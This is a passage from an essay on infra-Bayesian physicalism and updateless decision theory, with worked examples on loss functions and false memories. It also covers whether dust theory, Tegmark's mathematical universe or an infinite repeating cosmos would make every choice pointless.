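Suppose there is one program with three possible outputs, so Γ = {1, 2, 3}. Output 1 has a loss of 0, output 2 a loss of 4 and output 3 a loss of 10. By Ogren's definition of a computationalist hypothesis, the agent can't be confident of an output that nothing encodes. If its hypothesis allows the pair (1, {1, 2, 3}) with certainty, it must also allow (2, {1, 2, 3}) and (3, {1, 2, 3}), because the replacement step can send every output to 2 or every output to 3. The same reasoning applies to smaller sets:

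| Pair the hypothesis allows | Other pairs it must allow | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, {1}) | none | 0 |
| (1, {1, 2}) | (2, {1, 2}) | 4 |
| (1, {1, 3}) | (3, {1, 3}) | 10 |
| (1, {1, 2, 3}) | (2, {1, 2, 3}) and (3, {1, 2, 3}) | 10 |

When the agent is certain of α, its worst-case loss is the highest loss of any output in α. The agent gets full credit for the good output only if the world encodes that output.

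This rule isn't exact when α is uncertain. Suppose a fair coin determines whether α is {1, 2} or {1, 3}, and the hypothesis is otherwise as confident of output 1 as the definition allows. Averaging the second and third rows would give a loss of 7, but the worst case is 5. The output is the same however the coin lands, so it can't be 2 in one case and 3 in the other. Replacing 1 with 3 discards the half of the weight for which α is {1, 2}, which leaves a loss of 5, half of 10. Replacing 1 with 2 leaves a loss of 2, half of 4.

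Encoding the program's output isn't enough to lower the agent's loss, so the table doesn't show that the agent wants the world to run the program. Suppose a computer runs the program and shows the result on its screen, but the agent doesn't know the result. The agent's hypothesis then allows (1, {1}), (2, {2}) and (3, {3}), so the worst-case loss is 10, the same as if the screen were dark. The agent gets the loss of 0 in the table's first row only if it already knows that the output is 1.

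This follows because deleting α from the result of the bridge transform always gives back the original joint belief. A loss function that ignores α therefore has the same worst-case expected value before and after the transform. The same is true of Ogren's later version. The transform still determines which programs run, but this no longer affects the loss.

The remaining theory is close to UDT. If the agent also assumes that a policy determines what its code returns on every possible input, it evaluates the policy by considering all the computational universes in which its code follows that policy. This evaluation does not use α. The main difference from Dai's agent is that the physicalist agent has Knightian uncertainty about outputs and judges by the worst case, whereas Dai's agent uses probabilities from its mathematical intuition.

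The difference between valuing outputs alone and valuing instantiated outputs matters when Ann decides whether to pull Ben out of the river. The program for the rest of Ben's life returns the same result whether or not she saves him, so a UDT agent that cared only about this program would have no reason to do so. A UDT agent can want to save him only if it cares about a world program that contains Ann, Ben and the river, because the history in that program depends on whether she jumps in.

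Its utility function then needs a rule for recognizing Ben's life in that history. UDT therefore leaves whoever writes the utility function to decide when a physical process runs a computation. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, once Ann has decided which programs count as Ben, her loss function can refer to them directly, and the bridge transform determines whether the world runs them.

### Memories of things that never happened

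Kosoy and Appel also considered evaluating policies as UDT does, and decided against it. Under their naive definition (Definition 1.4), a pair (y, α) is compatible with a policy if the agent's code returns what the policy specifies on every history. Under their fair definition (Definition 1.5), the code has to match the policy only on histories that pass two tests:

- **Recorded actions.** At every earlier point in the history, all the elements of α agree that the agent's code returns the action the history records.
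- **Computer results.** The history can be part of a complete sequence of actions and observations in which the agent's computer gives the results that y specifies.

The selfish agent's loss function uses the same tests to exclude false memories and faulty computers.

For example, suppose an agent remembers taking pill A yesterday and recovering, and must now choose between A and B. Under the ordinary hypothesis, which has weight 0.7, the memory is genuine, and taking A has a loss of 0 while taking B has a loss of 5. Under the other hypothesis, which has weight 0.3, nothing computed yesterday's decision. A forger built the agent this morning with a false memory, and pill A is now poisoned, so taking A has a loss of 20 and taking B has a loss of 0.

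| Definition | Expected loss from a policy of taking A | Expected loss from a policy of taking B |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5 |
| Fair | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 9.5 |

The naive agent takes B. The fair agent takes A, because under the forgery hypothesis its policy doesn't determine what its code returns after a false memory. If it has no other information about that output, it has to assume the worst, a loss of 20, whatever its policy is. The forgery hypothesis then contributes the same amount to the value of both policies, so the agent's choice depends only on the case where the memory is genuine.

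The naive agent's reasoning is sound by its own standards. If the forged copy exists, the same code determines which pill it takes, and B would save it. But Kosoy and Appel objected that such an agent has no guarantee of learning anything, because learning requires trusting one's memory. A longer record of recoveries would not necessarily help, since a forger could produce that too. The fair agent can learn from its memories, but only by disregarding some runs of its own code.

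The fair definition doesn't exclude every forgery, because the computer's results are the only remembered observations it applies to, along with the agent's remembered actions. If the agent's code chose pill A yesterday, a false memory of recovering afterwards would pass both tests. Kosoy and Appel called the definition tentative. Their only result supporting it is that whether a pair is compatible with a policy never depends on what the policy does after actions it would not have taken.

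For an agent that cares about money but not about its own experiences, the fair definition gives the same answer as UDT in counterfactual mugging. An agent that hears "heads" doesn't remember taking an action that its code wouldn't have taken, so its policy applies to both Omega's simulation and the real request. Ogren describes physicalist agents as using functional decision theory, a later theory closely related to UDT.

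Kosoy later gave a case, based on Newcomb's problem, in which physicalist and UDT agents differ. In the original problem, Omega puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. In Kosoy's version, the agent first presses button A or button B, and Omega fills the closed box only if the agent would take it alone after pressing either button.

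A UDT agent adopts the policy of taking one box after either button, and gets the million. Suppose a physicalist agent with no other information about its own code presses A. Every history that begins with B now fails the test of recorded actions, so the agent's policy doesn't determine what its code would return after B. In the worst case, the code would return "take both boxes" after B, so Omega has left the closed box empty. The agent therefore takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

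In an earlier discussion, someone expected learning agents to solve related problems despite the difficulties. Kosoy replied that there was probably "a literal impossibility theorem lurking there". If so, an agent has to give up either some of these winnings or some of its ability to learn. A physicalist agent using the naive definition would get the million dollars, but it would also distrust its memory of recovering and take pill B.

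## If every computation already exists

For someone who values computations, Dai's suggestion that every mathematical structure may exist physically threatens to make every choice pointless. If the program for the rest of Ben's life is already running somewhere, Ann adds nothing by pulling him out of the river. The argument has three steps:

1. How bad the world is depends only on which computations it runs.
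2. The world runs all of them, whatever anyone does.
3. So nothing anyone does makes the world better or worse.

Putnam's argument about rocks reached the same conclusion, but only by using a loose standard for what counts as running a program. Here the conclusion can hold however strict the standard is, because working brains and computers elsewhere could run the programs.

Step 2 is also stronger than anything the 2021 bridge transform implies by itself. That transform always allows for every program to be running, but the argument needs a hypothesis on which they all certainly run. (An ordinary Bayesian agent has hardly any other kind.)

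### Dust theory

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), Paul Durham experiments on a Copy of himself, a computer simulation of his brain and body. The computer calculates the Copy's states in a scrambled order. At one point it jumps ten seconds ahead and then fills in the gap backwards, yet the Copy experiences the ten seconds in the usual order. Durham reasons that if the order and place of the states make no difference, they could lie scattered across space and time with no computer to connect them. Every possible life would then already exist, under some ordering, in the "dust" of events everywhere.

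*Dust: why I don't believe it*, a reader's response to the novel, objects that no computer could work out the Copy's final state, including memories of the ten seconds, without first calculating the states in between. In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers, Egan agreed that skipping those states is almost certainly impossible, but suggested that the computer could calculate them first in some obscure code and only later in the plain one. He also agreed that Durham's experiments prove nothing, because the Copy's starting state determines its final state however the computer calculates it.

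Egan doesn't take the theory very seriously, although he has yet to hear a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. Some people suggested that a sequence of states can be conscious only if each state really causes the next. He answered that, according to the theory, causality is nothing more than correlations between states. His own objection is that our universe is far too orderly. If every arrangement of dust that contains a lasting observer were real, arrangements with chaos around the observer would outnumber those with uniform physical laws by billions to one.

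Readers also asked Egan why his characters would still pursue their goals, since every outcome happens to some version of them anyway. He replied that some people would become passive and others wouldn't, and that he chose the more interesting story. He was predicting how people would behave, which doesn't give them a reason to act. His main regret about the novel concerns its depiction of intelligent life evolving inside a computer. He later decided that anyone who arranged this would be morally bankrupt, because billions of creatures would have to struggle and die along the way. If dust theory were true, all that suffering would exist whether or not anybody started the program, so his judgment makes sense only if the theory is false or if starting the program matters for some other reason.

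The amount of dust doesn't seem to matter. *Re: Upload rehearsal?*, a mailing-list message, quotes Egan as saying that if dust theory is true at all, he can't see how anyone could detect that the universe consisted of just two pieces of dust, called 1 and 0, used over and over. But then a life would depend almost entirely on the orderings rather than the dust. Orderings are mathematical objects, so dust theory is close to the view that mathematical existence is enough for a life.

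### The mathematical universe

In *Re: Permutation City*, Sandberg (2000) preferred the "everything theory", on which every consistent mathematical structure exists objectively. He thought that if this theory is true, people could actually do what Egan's characters do.

The physicist Max Tegmark defends a view of this kind, the mathematical universe hypothesis. A mathematical structure is a set of objects with relations between them, such as the whole numbers with addition. On Tegmark's hypothesis, our universe is one of these structures, and all the others exist physically in the same sense. In one of them, somebody just like Ann rescues somebody just like Ben from a river, and in another, Ben's counterpart drowns. Tegmark also considered a narrower version, the computable universe hypothesis, which includes only structures that computable functions define. He asked whether simulating a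 universe makes it exist any more than it already does as a mathematical structure.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that one short program could compute every computable universe by dividing its time among all programs. For example, program 1 gets steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, program 2 gets every second remaining step (2, 6, 10 and so on), and program 3 gets every second step still left (4, 12, 20 and so on). After 1,000 steps, program 1 has had 500 and program 10 has had only one, but every program eventually gets as many as it needs. In Schmidhuber's version, something runs the programs, whereas Tegmark's structures simply exist.

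In *What Ultimately Is There?*, Wolfram starts from physics and concludes that all computations exist. His project describes the universe as a network of points that changes step by step according to a simple rule. This raises the question of why the universe follows that rule and no other, and he answers that it follows all possible rules in all possible ways. He calls this the ruliad, "the entangled limit of all possible computational processes". Observers like us perceive only a little of it, because we can do only a limited amount of computation and we follow a single thread of experience. No theory specifies which part we occupy, just as physics doesn't specify which galaxy we live in.

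If the ruliad is all there is, step 2 is true almost by definition. Observers would differ only in their location in it, and a loss function in infra-Bayesian physicalism can't distinguish between runs of the same program.

Critics doubt that these theories are true or even informative. In *This review of Max Tegmark's book also occurs infinitely often*, the computer scientist Aaronson recalls calling the mathematical universe hypothesis "devoid of content". Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe* includes Nevin Climenhaga's objection that, on Tegmark's theory, most observers would be Boltzmann brains, which are assembled by chance movements of particles. Egan's objection to dust theory is similar. Tegmark's defenders can answer Climenhaga by giving simple structures far more weight than chaotic ones, but such weights can also be used to answer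 the argument for indifference.

### A universe that repeats itself

Step 2 can also follow from fairly ordinary physics. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, finds it plausible that space and time are both infinite. Telescopes can reach 46.5 billion light years in every direction, and nothing suggests that the universe has an edge. Space could be finite without an edge if it curved back on itself, but the part we can see appears to be flat. After the stars burn out, particles will keep moving, and by chance they will sometimes form very unlikely arrangements, including whole galaxies. Given infinite time, every arrangement with a probability above zero recurs infinitely often. If these include arrangements that match our galaxy to within a trillionth of a proton's radius for each particle, infinitely many near-duplicates of Ben will live lives just like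 his.

Tegmark and the physicist Brian Greene have claimed that in an infinite universe your duplicates play out every possible version of your choices. Satta, in *Evil Twins and the Multiverse*, accepts that there may be infinitely many people whose lives match yours from start to finish, but denies that your duplicates must therefore make every possible choice. We may be unable to rule out that a person with your past would choose differently, but that doesn't make the different choice physically possible. Step 2 should therefore cover only computations that have some physical chance of occurring. This restriction doesn't help Ann, because Ben's survival is physically possible and happens wherever someone enough like her jumps in.

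Infinite repetition is also a problem for people who add up value over every copy. Suppose Ann can either give money to a good charity or use it to burn down a neighbour's house. Schwitzgebel argues that either act will have infinitely many good and bad effects in the distant future, as the particles it disturbs disturb others in turn. The total value of each act is then a finite number plus infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Even a 0.01 percent chance that the universe is like this makes the expected value of every act undefined. He concludes that nobody should evaluate acts by their total expected value over the lifetime of the cosmos.

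A loss function like Kosoy and Appel's avoids infinite totals because further runs of the same program add nothing. But if every relevant program is already running, giving to charity and committing arson have the same loss. Schwitzgebel recommends celebrating the possibility of endless repetition, which would be odd for someone who thinks repeats add nothing.

### Adams and Lewis on indifference

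Philosophers had a similar dispute earlier about possible worlds. David Lewis defended modal realism, the thesis that our cosmos is one of a vast number of worlds with no causal or spatiotemporal connections between them (Bricker 2014, *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds*). On this view, for every way things might have gone, there is a real world in which they went that way. In 1974 Robert Adams asked what could be wrong with bringing about an evil if the same evil will occur in another world anyway. Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, gives a version of the argument about good deeds, in which failing to do one doesn't matter because a counterpart of yours in another world will do it.

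Lewis replied in section 2.6 of *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986). He accepted that nobody can change the total good and evil across all worlds, but he denied that people care about this total. As ePhilosopher summarizes the reply, our wants are mostly egocentric. Wishing that other worlds were different is idle, but wanting not to cause evil is not idle, because whether we cause it depends on what we do. Lewis thought that modal realism would lead to indifference only for an unusually pure utilitarian who wanted to maximize the good across all worlds.

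ePhilosopher suspects that Lewis's reply leads to incoherence, and Pruss, in *Possible Worlds*, lists ethical paradoxes among the problems with Lewis's account. The reply does seem to give the wrong reason for saving a drowning man if the only reason is that the rescuer avoids being someone who let him drown. Lewis could answer that loyalty and affection are egocentric too. Ann wants to save Ben because he is her friend, and she isn't friends with his counterparts.

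A computationalist about value can't rely on this answer as easily. Her loss function covers every computation the world runs, so in this respect she resembles Lewis's pure utilitarian. Filan and Kosoy discussed a case in which two agents live in separate universes and each grows the fruit that the other likes. Kosoy said that both agents gain if they count fruit in another universe as a real benefit. But if an agent counts it that way and also believes that every computation runs, it already has all the fruit it could want and has no reason to trade.

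### Weights

A computationalist can respond to the argument in at least four ways, which don't all work against every version of step 2:

| Reply | Dust theory | Mathematical universe | Infinite space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight the computations | Step 1 fails | Step 1 fails | Step 1 fails |
| Value what one's own program returns | Step 1 fails | Step 1 fails | Step 1 fails |
| Deny that abstract existence is instantiation | Step 2 fails | Step 2 fails only if Tegmark is wrong | Both steps stand |
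| Disregard hypotheses on which everything runs | Both steps stand | Both steps stand | Both steps stand |

If Ann weights computations, it matters how much of each one there is as well as which ones run. UDASSA provides such weights, based on the length of the shortest program that picks out an experience. Suppose the rest of reality gives Ben's later life a weight of 5, in some very small unit, and running it beside Ann's river would add 1. The total is 6 if she jumps and 5 if she stays on the bank. Jumping still raises the total if his life runs infinitely many times elsewhere, provided the weights shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

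The weights must depend on where or how a program runs. If Ann's loss fell by 2^−n for each n-bit program that runs, it would be the same whatever she did, because every program runs anyway. Since α doesn't record where anything runs, this reply means giving up Kosoy and Appel's kind of loss function. It also brings back the objection that people in remote places count for less.

Tegmark's defenders may need weights anyway to explain why we see an orderly world. But as Dai argued against Finney, a weight that determines what people should expect doesn't have to measure how much they matter.

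Weights on experiences can even make an act matter less than it seems to. In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2024) asks what an observer should expect to experience next, rather than what the world is like, and bases the answer on description length. He imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and simulate him after his death. The patient asks whether he will really wake up in the simulation. His doctor says there is nothing to be uncertain about, because the only facts are that a human being is here now and a computer will run a simulation later. On Kosoy and Appel's theory, the doctor is right, since α records only which inputs the patient's program runs on.

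Müller thinks the patient's question deserves an answer. His theory implies that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are, and so explains why observers should expect order. But it also implies that shutting down a simulation doesn't generally end the lives of the people inside it. Anyone deciding whether to shut one down could take this as a reason not to worry, which is a small-scale version of the argument for indifference.

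### What Ann's own program returns

Ann can also reject step 1 without changing Kosoy and Appel's definitions. Their loss function depends on both which programs run and what they return, and step 1 ignores what they return. If every program runs, α is {y}, but Ann doesn't know which y is correct until she decides. In some computational universes, her program returns "jump" when she sees Ben in the river, and in others it returns "stay". If the loss is 0 in the first kind and 10 in the second, she has a reason to jump, even though her decision doesn't affect which programs run.

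To use this reply, Ann needs a loss function that refers to her own program or to a larger program that includes it. The program for Ben's later life won't work, because it returns the same output whether or not she jumps. A simulation of Ann, Ben and the river ends better if she jumps. But if every program runs, so does a simulation with a different rescuer, Anti-Ann, who works out what Ann would do and does the opposite. Whatever Ann decides, one Ben lives and the other drowns. She can prefer that her own friend live, as Lewis's reply allows, but equal concern for both Bens gives her no reason to jump.

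Weights based on program length would break the tie. If reversing Ann's decision takes 10 extra bits, the simulation with Anti-Ann counts about a thousandth as much as the one with Ann, so jumping does far more good than harm. This is roughly how UDT can handle a list that includes every program.

In an infinite physical universe, every run of Ann's program on the same input gives the same output, so if she jumps, infinitely many duplicates at other rivers jump too. But people who only resemble her can still choose differently, so the world will contain both rescued and drowned Bens whatever she does.

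### Abstract existence and instantiation

Kosoy and Appel's loss function distinguishes a program's output, which is a mathematical fact, from whether the physical world runs that program. Someone can therefore believe that all computations exist in whatever way numbers do and still want the physical world to run the computations that make up Ben's life.

This distinction answers dust theory, although dust is physical. If Durham's program had returned something different, the computer running his scrambled Copy would have gone through different states. The world therefore instantiates the Copy's program, whatever order the computer calculates the states in. Scattered dust would be the same whatever the program returned. Only the ordering that picks out a life would change, and nothing physical contains that ordering. We can accept that the order of the Copy's states doesn't matter and still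 hold that the Copy needs the computer.

Under the bridge transform, the correlation that matters is between the physical world and the program's output, not between one state and the next. Dust has no such correlation, so Egan's remark about causality doesn't successfully defend the dust theory.

The bridge transform can't exclude Tegmark's structures in the same way. If the physical world includes every structure, it includes universes full of working brains and computers, whose states do depend on what their programs return. To avoid step 2, a computationalist has to reject Tegmark's hypothesis and hold that a structure can exist mathematically without existing physically. Similarly, if a physical machine runs Schmidhuber's program forever, the world instantiates every program that finishes, but the program instantiates nothing if it is only a mathematical object.

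Cresswell argued that Adams's objection applies equally whether other worlds are concrete, as Lewis thought, or abstract, because a statement about what someone ought to do can be true or false in a world before anyone settles what worlds are. The corresponding distinction, between a computation existing abstractly and the physical world encoding it, does matter for a computationalist about value, because her loss depends on whether the physical world encodes the computation.

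It doesn't help if the universe is infinite. A chance pattern that matches Ben's next brain state doesn't instantiate his program, just as the device full of random noise didn't. But some chance arrangements are entire galaxies, which develop according to the usual physical laws. The brains in them are physical and run programs in the same way ours do.

### Disregarding hypotheses on which everything runs

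Kosoy and Appel's agent may have to give considerable weight to a hypothesis that every computation is running. Schmidhuber's program for running them all is only a few lines long, so the hypothesis that a machine is running it can be very simple. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because it predicts every observation the agent could make.

Even so, Kosoy and Appel pointed out that such hypotheses typically have little influence on what the agent does, because everything happens whatever the agent does. Suppose Ann gives a weight of 0.999 to an infinite universe in which every computation runs, and 0.001 to a small one in which the rest of Ben's life runs only if she saves him. Her loss is 0 if the rest of his life runs and 10 if it doesn't.

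| Policy | Loss in the small universe | Loss in the infinite universe | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | 10 | 0 | 0.01 |

Ann jumps, as she would if she were certain that the universe was small. Even a 99.9 percent chance that the universe is infinite doesn't affect her choice, whereas a 0.01 percent chance would make every expected value undefined for someone who adds up value over the whole cosmos.

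Kosoy and Appel noted an exception, which they thought contrived. Hypotheses on which everything runs keep their influence if, for example, the loss depends only on the agent's actions, not its observations. Only part of the loss needs to work this way. Suppose Ann slightly dislikes jumping into rivers, so her loss rises by 0.1 if her program returns "jump", whatever else runs. Jumping now has an expected loss of 0.1, while staying still has one of 0.01, so she lets Ben drown. She would save him only if she gave the small universe a weight above 0.01. The infinite universe has nearly all the weight, and her decision changes the loss there only through her dislike of jumping.

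Human preferences are often partly about our own acts. People want not to lie or break promises, and Lewis's reply to Adams depends on people wanting not to cause evil. An agent with such preferences can't disregard hypotheses under which every computation runs. If Ann hates abandoning a friend more than she dislikes jumping, she will save Ben even if she is certain that the universe is infinite. But under that hypothesis, the difference in her loss between saving him and not saving him comes entirely from what she does, not from whether his life continues.

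If Ann's loss depends only on whether Ben's life runs, she jumps because there is a small chance that the universe isn't infinite. If somebody proved to her that it is infinite, she would have no reason left to jump, and by her own standard nothing would be lost if Ben drowned. Disregarding the infinite universe is a good rule for choosing while Ann is uncertain, but it doesn't show that anything is at stake if that universe is real.

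Most people would say that Ben's life was at stake however large the universe is. Counting every run of his life, as Bostrom would, can justify this but requires an answer to Schwitzgebel's infinite totals. Weighting each run by its location would also work. Kosoy and Appel's loss function allows neither, because α is the same whether or not Ben survives in this particular river.
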